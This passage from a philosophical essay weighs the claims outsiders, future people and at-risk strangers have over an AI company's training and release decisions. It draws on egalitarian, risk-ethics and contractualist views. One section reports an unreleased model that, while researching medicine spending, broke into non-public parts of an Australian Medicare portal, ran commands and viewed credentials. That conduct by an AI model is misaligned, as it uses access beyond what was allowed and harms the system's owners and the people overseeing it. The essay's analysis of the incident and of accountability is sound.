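Relational equality, the ideal of people living together as equals, might also apply to the farmer, even though he has no tie to Anthropic. Cossette-Lefebvre argues that people should promote it everywhere, because being treated as an equal is good for a person. It helps protect basic rights, and he thinks it has value even when it doesn't. He wants everyone to have the means to stand as an equal in their own political setting. That would give outsiders a reason to care if officials in Chad treated the farmer as an inferior, but it would not give him an equal say with Anthropic's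 directors in the company's decisions.

### The person born in 2090

Cooperation requires benefits to flow both ways. A model that Anthropic trains in 2027 could benefit someone born in 2090, but that person cannot work for the company in 2027 or pay the taxes that fund the courts it relies on. The gap in time also rules out mutual accountability. Almost all of the 2027 directors will be dead before that person is old enough to hold them accountable by dismissing, suing or embarrassing them.

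*Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?* (Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, 2025) examines which relational reasons for equality still apply between generations. Relational egalitarians usually want to limit differences in wealth among people who live at the same time. They worry that large gaps let the rich control the poor, make poor people feel ashamed, and make competition for jobs unfair. They also think a government that owes everyone a benefit, such as health care, fails to show equal concern if some people get less of it.

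Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that none of these reasons applies between generations that never overlap. People alive now will have the same power over people in 2090 regardless of how rich either group is. The two groups don't share a society in which one could humiliate the other, they don't compete for the same jobs, and no authority distributes benefits to both.

One could try to link today's adults to a child born in 2090 through someone whose life overlaps with both, such as a baby born in 2026, who will be 64 in 2090. If equality matters between today's adults and the baby, and between the baby and the child, perhaps it matters between today's adults and the child. But relational equality permits small gaps, which add up. If each generation were 30% richer than the one before, neighbouring generations might still live as equals, but the tenth would be more than ten times as rich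 as the first.

People today still have power over future people, however. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns hold that people relate as equals only if nobody has unchecked power over others and everyone's interests receive due consideration. People in 2090 will have the same power over those who come after them, but that does not make their relation with people today equal, any more than abused children become their parents' equals because they will one day be parents themselves.

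One could object that the company and these people have no social relation, because the effect runs only one way. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen imagines several Robinson Crusoes on separate islands who can send one another food by raft but cannot meet. He thinks relational equality does not apply to them. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns agree, but they compare generations to two villages on a river that have no dealings with each other. The upstream village can divert the water, take all the fish or dump its waste, and the people downstream have to live with the results year after year. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think this influence puts the villages in a social relation because it is significant, continuing and known to both.

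Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download looks like diverting the river, because nobody can recall the copies. Delaying training by six weeks looks more like sending a raft, unless the delay has a lasting effect on whether people keep control of AI. But it is not obvious why duration should matter so much. If a raft carried a poison that killed everyone on the next island in an afternoon, their complaint would hardly be weaker. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns can reply that this would be a terrible wrong but not a failure to live as equals.

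*Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account* (Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) compares four accounts of what makes people socially related. The choice among them affects who should have a say, because many relational egalitarians value democracy as a way for socially related people to decide as equals.

| Two people are socially related if | People born in 2090 included? | Dead people included? |
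|---|---|---|
| One can communicate with the other | Yes | No |
| Each can communicate with the other | No | No |
| One can treat the other in a way egalitarians object to | Yes | Yes |
| Each can treat the other in a way egalitarians object to | No | No |

People alive now can leave a letter for people in 2090, but cannot get an answer. They can also treat future people as inferiors, for instance by passing a constitutional amendment that will take the vote from black citizens in thirty years. The dead can be treated as inferiors too, as when a son publishes his late father's manuscript but not his late mother's, because he thinks women should not write books.

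Each account has a drawback. The two-way accounts leave out a paralysed patient who cannot communicate and whose nurse racially abuses him, because he can do nothing to her in return. The account based on one-way mistreatment covers him, but it gives dead people a place in today's democratic decisions, which hardly anyone accepts. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen suggest that the least bad option may be to use one idea of a social relation for justice and another for democracy. In that case, the person born in 2090 could have a claim to just treatment but not to a say.

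Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think it is enough for institutions to include and protect future people's interests in present decisions. They mention parliamentary committees, constitutional provisions, an ombudsman, and a proposal by Patrick Taylor Smith in which several guardians of the future check one another. Such an ombudsman could demand reasons from a company before a release that nobody could undo. This would protect a person born in 2090 without giving them a claim to be as rich as people were in 2026.

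Caney's argument gives future people a stronger claim, at least in principle, because a year of birth is as arbitrary as a birthplace. But if AI makes the world of 2090 very rich, people alive now will have the smaller share, and nobody in 2090 can send anything back to them. An egalitarian might then put a patient who needs a cure this year ahead of people who will have plenty. If AI leaves the world in ruins, people in 2090 will have the smaller share. The capabilities approach is simpler to apply, since it depends only on whether people in 2090 will reach the thresholds. Rawls's account is relational, but even he gives future citizens of the same society more than bare survival, because he asked each generation to save enough for the next to keep just institutions going. O'Neill's test also includes future people, because Anthropic assumes they will exist when it says it works for humanity's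 long-term benefit.

Wallace's approach faces the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. A large decision about AI changes where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. After sixty years, it may have changed who exists almost everywhere. Suppose a reckless release in 2027 leaves the world of 2090 poor and dangerous. Someone born into that world cannot say that a more careful company would have made their life better, because they would then never have existed. It is therefore hard to see how the company wronged them.

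One reply is that an action can wrong someone without making them worse off. In an example from James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal wronged him even though it saved his life. Similarly, someone born in 2090 might be glad to exist and still complain that the company ignored the interests of whoever would be alive then.

This reply works only if somebody is alive in 2090 to make the complaint. If AI killed everyone before then, the people who died would have had a claim against the company, but the person who would have been born in 2090 would not, because they would never exist. Yet many people would consider the loss of all future generations the worst part of the disaster.

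## Whether being put at risk is itself a tie

Someone could use an AI model to design a disease that kills a farmer in Chad who has never dealt with the company that trained the model. If endangering a stranger creates a relation with him, relational accounts of justice cover everyone frontier AI endangers, which may be everyone alive. If it doesn't, the farmer's claim has to rest on his being a person, and anyone who thinks people owe strangers very little will conclude that his claim is weak.

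A tie has to exist before the decision it bears on, so danger that begins with a January decision to train a model cannot count as one. But companies have already released many models, and if these endanger the farmer, he has been at risk for some time. He is like a man who lives below a dam and has never met its owner. It would be odd to call the two unconnected when she considers raising the water level.

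A relational theorist can grant this and reply that danger is the wrong kind of connection, since the man neither obeys the dam's owner nor works with her. He doesn't need a tie to object to drowning, just as the cyclist in Wallace's example doesn't need one to object to a careless driver. Both points are fair, but a duty not to harm people doesn't by itself determine how much risk one may impose on them, and almost everything people do creates some risk for somebody.

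### One-sided risk

The legal theorist George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that the victim of an accident has a right to compensation if the injurer imposed a risk on her that was greater in degree and different in kind from any she imposed on him. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do nothing comparable to him. If he crashes into a house, he owes the owner compensation even if he flew carefully. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither owes the other compensation unless one was negligent.

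Whether a risk is one-sided depends on whether the people nearby create similar risks themselves. In a nineteenth-century English case, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the courts made the reservoir's owner pay although he had built it lawfully. Fletcher thinks the owner would have owed nothing in textile country, where the neighbours had mills and reservoirs of their own.

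Two AI companies that release similar models put each other at risk, roughly as the two pilots do. The farmer releases nothing, so the risk to him is one-sided, even if AI might kill the companies' directors too. A pilot who crashes into a house may also die, but the homeowner did nothing to endanger the pilot.

The owner of the software firm in Lyon also adds a little to the risks of AI, because somebody could misuse her product. But she endangers the company much less than it endangers her. Her profits from AI don't affect her claim, because Fletcher compares only the risks. Likewise, a frequent flyer whose house is hit by a plane can claim as much as a neighbour who never flies.

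In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral rationale for Fletcher's test. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. This would probably weaken the Lyon owner's claim, because she gains from AI and chose to build on it. The farmer's claim would remain as strong, because he gains little and cannot avoid the risk, while the company can.

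Fletcher allows two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. His example of compulsion is a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman. The driver endangered a crowd of pedestrians, but nobody could fairly expect him to stay in his seat. Competition from rivals is a weaker excuse for an AI company, because losing customers is not much like facing a gun. Fletcher also points out that people who blast rock or dust crops usually take up the work voluntarily, knowing its dangers. The same is true of AI developers, whose leaders have published warnings about their own products.

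Fletcher gives a right to roughly equal security to "all individuals in society", and he models this right on Rawls's first principle of justice, which Rawls wrote for a single society. A statist might conclude that the farmer has no such right against an American company. The examples don't support this restriction, however. If a pilot from Texas crashed into a house just across the Mexican border, it would be strange if the owner's claim depended on which side of the river she lived on.

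A bigger problem for the farmer is that Fletcher's principle lets victims claim compensation but not stop the activity, because he thinks society often needs some people to bear more risk than others. A company could therefore train its model in January and pay for any injuries later. But no company could pay for a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or be compensated.

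### A fair system of risk-taking

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks what justifies exposing people to a risk. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. This right must have exceptions, because otherwise nobody could drive a car, and he looks for a rule that identifies which exceptions are justified.

A stranger's journey through a town may be of no use to a resident, but she gains from an arrangement in which strangers may endanger her by driving and she may endanger them in the same way. A rule that every risk must benefit the person exposed to it would forbid such journeys. A rule that total benefits need only be greater than the risk would let a factory poison its neighbours as long as its customers gained enough. The driving arrangement is close to Fletcher's idea of reciprocal risk, but Hansson thinks that idea is too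 narrow, because people also exchange different risks. For example, one person may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, and use a product from a factory that endangers somebody else.

Hansson therefore considers allowing any risk that is part of a social system from which the person gains. But such a system could protect one class of workers from nearly all danger while giving another class the dangerous jobs and a life barely better than they would have outside society. He rules this out by also requiring fairness. His final principle allows exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

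The Lyon owner probably gains from such a system. Suppose AI gives her a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. Road accidents kill about one person in 20,000 in France each year, and she presumably still drives. The risk from AI is much smaller, and her income from AI is easily worth it. It is less clear that the system is fair to her, since she may have no one to go to for help if someone uses a model to attack her firm.

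The farmer runs at least as large a risk, because he lives far from a good hospital, and he has no AI business to offset it. Hansson's principle allows indirect exchanges, so a cheap new drug could count as his benefit, but only if it reached him. A company can't justify endangering him this year by pointing to a cure that might be available in Chad in twenty years. A trivial benefit wouldn't be enough either, because the system must also be fair.

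This reverses the usual relational argument. A statist says the farmer has no claim to fair terms because he and the company share no system of rules. On Hansson's principle, the company may endanger him only if they share a fair system. The company could reduce the risk or bring him into such a system, perhaps by paying for vaccines and clinics in the places it endangers.

A statist could answer that Hansson's principle is meant for members of one society, and that people owe foreigners only a duty not to harm them. He then has to say how much risk counts as harm. Not every risk can count, because then flying a plane over a foreign country would harm the people below. He could choose a threshold, and Hansson reports that the most common proposals treat a risk of death below one in 100,000 or one in a million as too small to matter. Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of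 Philosophy, quotes Nozick's objection to thresholds, which is that if stealing a penny violates someone's rights, there is no obvious reason why a small chance of killing her should not.

Legal thresholds are often arbitrary, so this objection is not decisive. But a threshold that works for a factory with a thousand neighbours may not work for a company that endangers eight billion people. Hansson's position seems stronger, though his principle gives the farmer less than a cosmopolitan would want. It covers only the terms on which a company endangers him, so if the company stopped endangering him, he could not use it to ask for a share of the profits.

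### The taxi and the bridge

Asking people for their consent looks like a more direct way to respect them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) begins with a case in which this clearly works. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the passenger says no.

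Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He describes three differences that he thinks make Altman's duty to hold back stronger than the driver's. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger in the AI case, the possible benefits and losses are both vastly greater, and Altman asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking, while the driver asked his passengers. It is doubtful that the greater benefits strengthen the duty, since five minutes is much easier to give up than a cure for a disease.

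He then asks how small the danger would have to be. If a release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

That is a lot of deaths for one product, and Häggström gives the figure very serious weight, but he does not think it is enough to forbid the release. The calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists disagree about whether to trust such calculations. If we also count 10 million billion possible future people, the same one-in-a-million chance gives 10 billion expected deaths. With more extravagant estimates of the future population, even a probability of 1 in 10^30 gives trillions. Taken literally, these numbers would make it hard to justify crossing the street, since any action has some minute chance of starting a catastrophe.

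The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance that continued AI development kills everyone, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a figure like this to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 of them.

Requiring each person's consent would avoid the need to choose an acceptable number, but it would give each person a veto. Hansson points out that someone could then forbid her neighbour to drive, and the neighbour could forbid her to heat her house with coal, resulting in what he calls "a society of stalemates". Häggström agrees that a veto for everyone would have prevented much of the technological progress that made people richer. He also accepts Hansson's point that any weaker arrangement is not informed consent, because a person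 who cannot refuse has not consented.

Some contract theorists ask instead what people would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance. Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst-off members fare best. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest expected well-being. The two rules can give opposite answers about a risky technology. Hansson doubts that people who use different rules for risk would reach an agreement.

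Häggström prefers collective democratic consent. He expects AI to transform work and the rest of society even if it kills nobody, and he thinks doing this to people without democratic approval would be unjust. Approval would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he thinks neither condition is met at present.

It matters a lot whose elections these are. Häggström wants strict regulation first in the United States and then through binding international agreements. The US citizen could take part in the first stage, but the farmer would have to wait for the second, when his government might represent him badly or not at all. Goodin's view about the possibly affected would support a worldwide vote, which would include the farmer but could also go against him. He would then still have a good reason to object, just as one of the three passengers would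 if the other two wanted to jump the bridge.

Democratic approval is therefore a way to decide fairly when not everyone consents, which makes it closer to Hansson's fair system than to the taxi. It can justify imposing a risk on someone who voted against it, but only if the rest of the system also treats her fairly.

### Independent and shared risks

A one-in-a-million risk to each of 8 billion people can take two different forms. Suppose a widely used medical model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving each person fatal advice, independently of everyone else. Between 7,700 and 8,300 people would then almost certainly die. If the risk is instead a one-in-a-million chance that people lose control of a model and it kills everyone, probably nobody will die.

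| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 999,999 in a million |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

Most large dangers from AI probably fall between the two. If a disease has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping and would then kill a random tenth of humanity, it also gives each person a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying.

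Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, disagree about how to judge such risks. They hold that an action is right only if one can justify it to each person, and most of them refuse to add up different people's complaints. On this view, one should save Ann's life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers. A person's complaint is less clear when an action puts her at risk but probably won't harm her.

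Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains the two main answers with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick takes the ex ante view, which judges by each child's prospects. Rüger values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, so the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and is the better choice for every one of them. Contractualists who take the ex post view judge by outcomes and choose the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who cannot use one leg.

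Suppose a new model would make its users' work easier but save no lives. A contractualist who judges by prospects treats the independent and shared risks alike, since each person's chance of dying is the same either way. The Lyon owner would probably accept either risk for the sake of her firm. The farmer gains nothing, so the company has to compare his complaint with the complaints of people who would otherwise go without the model. His complaint is a millionth as strong as one against certain death, so an ordinary benefit to someone else could outweigh it.

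A contractualist who judges by outcomes would forbid the release if the risks are independent, because somebody will almost certainly die and no user's convenience matters as much as a life. If the risk is shared, there will probably be no deaths to complain about. Rüger, who favours a version of this view, thinks it should take account of how likely the deaths are. In another of Frick's cases, one can either rescue a trapped miner or make the mine safer for a hundred others, which would save two lives on average. Rüger calculates only about a 60% chance that two or more of the hundred would otherwise die, and says one should not treat those deaths as certain. The same reasoning would discount everyone's complaint about the shared risk to almost nothing. The outcome view would then forbid the medical model but probably permit a small chance of extinction.

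Many people will find this backwards, but the reason is surprisingly hard to state, because the expected deaths are equal and each of the 8 billion possible victims would lose one life in either case. One reason is that people can correct a mistake only if some survive it. After the first deaths from the medical model, regulators could withdraw it and courts could award compensation to the families. Another reason is that extinction would prevent future generations from existing, but people who never exist can hardly have a claim against the company. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that people typically have only extremely weak claims to efforts to prevent catastrophes, whether those claims are judged by people's prospects or by outcomes.

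A person may also be more cautious about large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of preferring a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty do, although the second has fewer expected deaths. Maximising expected value rules out this preference, but the preference doesn't seem unreasonable. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) argues that one should sometimes act to prevent a small risk to a large number of people, contrary to the most popular versions of both contractualist views.

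Both views also have trouble with more common cases. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that a contractualist who looks at outcomes can hardly justify most public policies, since somebody usually gets hurt. One who looks only at prospects may end up with ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Rüger's main objection to judging by prospects is that whether someone is saved can then depend on whether people know who is in danger. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weak. He will either shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with minor disfigurements. If everyone can see Zeta in the weak box, Frick's view requires saving her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, so shooting at it is better for each of them in prospect, and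 Frick's view lets Zeta die.

An AI company could exploit this by not finding out whom its model endangers. Frick partly answers this problem, because he excuses ignorance only if learning more would cost more than we can reasonably expect people to spend. So if a cheap test would show that a model is especially dangerous for people in places with few doctors, the company should run it.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This gives the farmer a complaint even if he dies of old age, which fits the idea that living under a risk is a relation of its own. If the risk is one in a million, though, his complaint is presumably small.

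### Disputed probabilities

A sceptic can object that one in a million is an invented number. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction in double-digit percentages and reports that Amodei estimated 10 to 25% in 2023, while many other people think it is negligible. There are no past extinctions by AI to check these figures against. If the danger is not real, the company is not imposing it on anyone, and imagining it doesn't give a person a claim over the company's decisions.

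People have gone ahead with a risky project before without knowing whether the danger was real. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but in their report, as quoted by Häggström, they called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

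*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that the strength of a complaint should depend on the objective risk, not on what people know about it. On this view, a farmer in 1945 had no complaint about the risk to the atmosphere, because there was no such risk. But he could still complain that the physicists went ahead before they had good enough reason to rule it out. Hansson gives the example of a man who has carefully checked a revolver and would say he knows it is empty, but who can still reasonably refuse to let anyone point it at his head and pull the trigger.

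If an airline is unsure whether an engine is faulty, it should delay the flight, even though the engine may turn out to be fine. With AI, a delay could also lead to deaths, so uncertainty doesn't mean that Anthropic must keep waiting in January, though it does affect what the company has to show. Häggström thinks developers should demonstrate that the risk is small before they release a model. A sceptic will answer that nobody can prove a new technology safe, so this demand would work like a veto.

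Outsiders can make the more modest request to see the company's evidence about whether a model is safe. This claim does not depend on any particular estimate of the risk, since the company can show them good evidence if it has it, and they have reason to want to know if it has none. Hansson adds that for a non-expert, much of the risk may be that the experts are wrong, so the company's own assurance is not enough. Some evidence would help criminals if it were published, but independent examiners could review it confidentially.

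A claim to compensation also survives the sceptic's objection. If a model has helped someone injure the farmer, he must still show what caused the injury, but nobody needs to estimate how likely it was. Other dangers are no longer speculative. The break-in at Hugging Face is enough reason to believe that AI agents can attack a company's computers, whatever the risk of extinction.

Claims that depend on a particular probability are much less secure, including the demand that a company stop training because it will kill 8,000 people on average. But these claims regain their force if the pessimists are right about the probability. At a 10% risk of extinction, the farmer's chance of dying would be 100,000 times as high as in the comparison above, and even a contractualist who judges by prospects would put his claim ahead of almost any benefit short of saving lives.

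## Who must answer the claim, and what it entitles people to

The farmer in Chad has a claim worth something only if somebody in particular has to answer it. Otherwise, if he asks to see the evidence that a new model is safe, Anthropic could refer him to the US government, which could refer him to his own government, which has no such evidence.

### Companies that follow the rules

Rawls gave the best-known argument that outsiders should take their claims to governments. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he divides the work of justice in two. Laws and taxes keep background conditions fair, and people and associations pursue their own aims within those rules, confident that someone else is making the necessary corrections. On this view, an AI company that obeys fair rules has done its part, and anyone who wants a larger share of its profits or a say over its plans should ask lawmakers.

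Outsiders might have reason to like this arrangement. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers to decide how much of the company's income should go to Chad, and two conscientious managers would probably choose different amounts. A company that gave away a tenth of its revenue might also lose its customers to one that gave away nothing, while a tax would apply to both.

Liam Murphy rejects the division in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), arguing that the basic principles of justice for institutions apply to people too. Suppose a rich woman in an unjust country can either spend her money on a campaign for fairer taxes, which will probably fail, or give it directly to families whom the present taxes leave poor. On Rawls's view, she has a duty of justice to work for better institutions. Murphy finds it strange that people should have a duty to bring about just institutions but no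 duty to promote whatever those institutions are for. He accepts leaving most of the work to governments where they do it better, but he treats this division as a convenience that does not excuse people from acting when governments fail.

A Rawlsian can answer that people need to know what they may keep and what they may build, which they couldn't if each had to work out directly what justice required. That is persuasive where a government has already made reasonably fair rules, but many rules for frontier AI do not exist yet. Rawls also thought that people have a natural duty to help set up just institutions where there are none, if doing so does not burden them too much. So even on his view, an AI company that fights every attempt to regulate it has not met this duty.

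This dispute is about outsiders' claims to a share of the benefits and a say in the company's decisions. Both sides accept that a company must not injure people, even where the law allows it.

### A responsibility of the company's own

In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie had drafted. Under these principles, states must protect people from human rights abuses, including abuses by companies. Companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights, which goes beyond obeying national law and holds even if the state neglects its own duty.

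A company has to find out whom its work may harm, consult them, try to prevent the harm and explain publicly what it is doing. If it causes or contributes to harm, it should help repair that harm. If it cannot deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that would become irreparable if it delayed.

The farmer qualifies although he has no tie to the company, because an engineered disease would threaten his life. The labeller in Nairobi also qualifies, even though a contractor employs her, because companies should use their influence over business partners. The software owner in Lyon is entitled to less, because losing a supplier does not usually violate a human right.

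No court enforces the principles. Ruggie chose "responsibility" over "duty" to mark this, and he based the responsibility largely on what societies expect of companies. That basis seems weak, because a company would hardly gain the right to endanger people if society stopped expecting better. A more convincing basis is that people have claims to life and health against anyone who could violate them, including a company. Even then, the principles cover only part of what Murphy would ask, because they require a company to respect rights but not to share its profits or give anyone a vote.

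### What a company cannot give

An AI company may be unable to give people a democratic say even if it wants to. Erman and Furendal (2024) argue in *The democratization of global AI governance and the role of tech companies* that these companies currently lack the authority this requires. They have epistemic authority, because other people rely on them to judge what AI can do, and market authority, which comes from their economic power. But a "democratic agent", in Erman and Furendal's sense, decides on behalf of other people because those people have authorised it to. Nobody has authorised OpenAI or Anthropic in this way, whereas EU citizens authorise the European Parliament directly by electing it and the European Commission indirectly through the governments that appoint it.

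Suppose Anthropic invited everyone on Earth to vote online on whether to begin training in January. It would have chosen the question, the date and the options, and it could ignore the result. On Erman and Furendal's account, the company could still be an "agent of democracy", meaning that it strengthens values such as transparency and accountability, so long as it isn't merely trying to win customers' trust. Strengthening those values would make later democratic control easier, but it isn't itself democratic control.

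Erman and Furendal are more hopeful about organisations with moral authority. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor humanitarian law, and governments might one day give another body a similar mandate over AI. Such a body could act for the farmer in a way that Anthropic cannot.

Their argument limits what outsiders can demand of a company, but it also raises a question about the company's own authority. If nobody authorised Anthropic to decide for other people, it is unclear who authorised it to decide how much risk they should bear. Its managers could reply that they are only choosing what to build and that governments are free to stop them. That reply is weaker for companies that try to influence governments, as Erman and Furendal mention OpenAI did when it lobbied lawmakers during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

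### The Medicare breach

Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it broke into non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. There it ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records.

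This happened on 18 June. OpenAI learnt of it in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, raised the incident at the UN General Assembly. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, where Sam Altman had declined to appear.

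Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident, and had just told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that companies could still choose whether to report such breaches.

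### What Australians' claim rested on

Australia's market gave it bargaining power with OpenAI, but its claim did not depend on that market. Kwon probably flew to Sydney because OpenAI does business in Australia. OpenAI also wanted an exemption from Australian copyright law for training its models, which the government had refused. Suppose the model had instead broken into a portal at Chad's health ministry while looking for malaria figures, and OpenAI sold nothing in Chad. The ministry would have had the same complaint, though OpenAI might not have sent anyone to N'Djamena to hear it.

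A driver who dents a parked car should leave a note, even if she has never met the owner. OpenAI was in a similar position from August. It knew that its model had looked at credentials on the portal, but the agency that ran the portal did not know and so could not respond. OpenAI had not intended the break-in, but it chose to wait before telling anyone. The intrusion alone seems enough to entitle Australia to prompt notice, an explanation and help with repairs.

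A statist can accept this conclusion but will find it harder to fit into his theory. The pre-political rights that Nagel says everyone must respect include bodily integrity, but he and Murphy argued in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that law creates property rights. Rawls would say that peoples must respect one another's independence, but his principle binds peoples, so on that view Australia's complaint would be against the United States. It would be strange if OpenAI could have kept quiet and left the US government to answer Australia.

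The claim does not require serious damage either. Albanese himself called the direct implications minor, and the information the model took is now public. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines someone who lets himself into your house while you are out, takes a nap in your bed and leaves no trace. The intruder has wronged you even though you are no worse off.

The agency was the direct victim of the breach, and ordinary Australians were less clearly wronged. The duty to notify whoever was harmed is therefore owed to the agency. A public hearing goes further than notification, and the better reason for holding one is that more breaches are likely. OpenAI will keep training models that can reach Australian computers, so Australians have reason to ask what it has changed. Their claim rests on their exposure to future risk, so New Zealanders could make it too.

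The breach also matters for Anthropic's choice in January. OpenAI's model got into a foreign government's files before any customer had used it. Starting to train a model can therefore affect strangers directly, including people in countries where the company has no customers, yet the AI Act largely does not regulate research before release. This risk strengthens these people's claim to safeguards during training, but it does not give them a vote on when training starts.

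### Redress

People whom a company has wronged have the simplest claim, because whoever wronged them owes them something. They still need someone who can enforce that claim. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation into the breach because they had received no formal report of a crime. It was also unclear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law.

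In November 2026 Albanese announced a regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents quickly. The government also agreed to consider a new offence for a developer whose model causes harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent. A bill should reach parliament in 2027. The standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports.

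None of the five example people lives in Australia, so each would need their own government to copy the plan. The US citizen would gain most from an American version, because American courts can reach the companies' staff and assets. The Lyon owner already has part of the plan, since the AI Act requires the makers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. Kenya might be able to threaten to cut a company off from its Kenyan users, which would help the labeller if a model injured her, but not with her wages. The farmer is worse off, because Chad could not make that threat to a company that sells nothing there. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the Australian government's own review mention a common international standard for reporting, which would help him more. The person born in 2090 could not sue anyone, and would benefit only if the threat of penalties made companies more careful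 now.

The main drawback is that companies may look less hard for their own mistakes if they expect prosecution for whatever they find. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such searches. The law could reduce this reluctance to search by punishing concealment more severely than the accident itself.

### A hearing across the border

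People whom a project puts at risk can ask for reasons and a chance to object, even if they have not been harmed. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment, already gives people this across borders. If a country plans something like a nuclear power station that is likely to cause significant harm in another country, it must notify that country and give the public there an opportunity to take part equivalent to its own public's. It must then take due account of the comments it receives and send the other country its decision with reasons, but it may still build. In 2016 the committee that oversees the treaty found that Britain had broken it by not notifying other countries about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant.

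People across the border are entitled to a hearing, though not a vote, if they are likely to be harmed, even if they don't trade with the builder or live under its government. However, the duty to hear them comes from a treaty that binds only its members, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. Also, nobody can map where an AI model's harms might fall the way engineers can map where radiation from a power station might go.

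Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a simpler measure in October 2026. Before training or releasing a frontier system, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan, who decided, and whether anyone can still undo the decision. The public would see a summary naming the person who decided. A company could start alone, without telling its rivals anything about what its models can do.

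A summary would give the US citizen, the farmer, the labeller and the Lyon owner the same information but no way to reply. An Espoo-style comment period would let them respond. The labeller could point out a danger the company's staff had missed, and the Lyon owner could explain what withdrawing a model would do to her firm. Someone would have to speak for the person born in 2090, perhaps an ombudsman of the kind Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest.

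Hearings take time, and the company may ignore what it hears. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that if a record cannot change anything, "the name is decoration". But here a hearing would have delayed Anthropic very little, because it had already decided to wait at least six weeks. It could have published its reasons for starting in January and collected objections while it waited.

### Authority to stop a project

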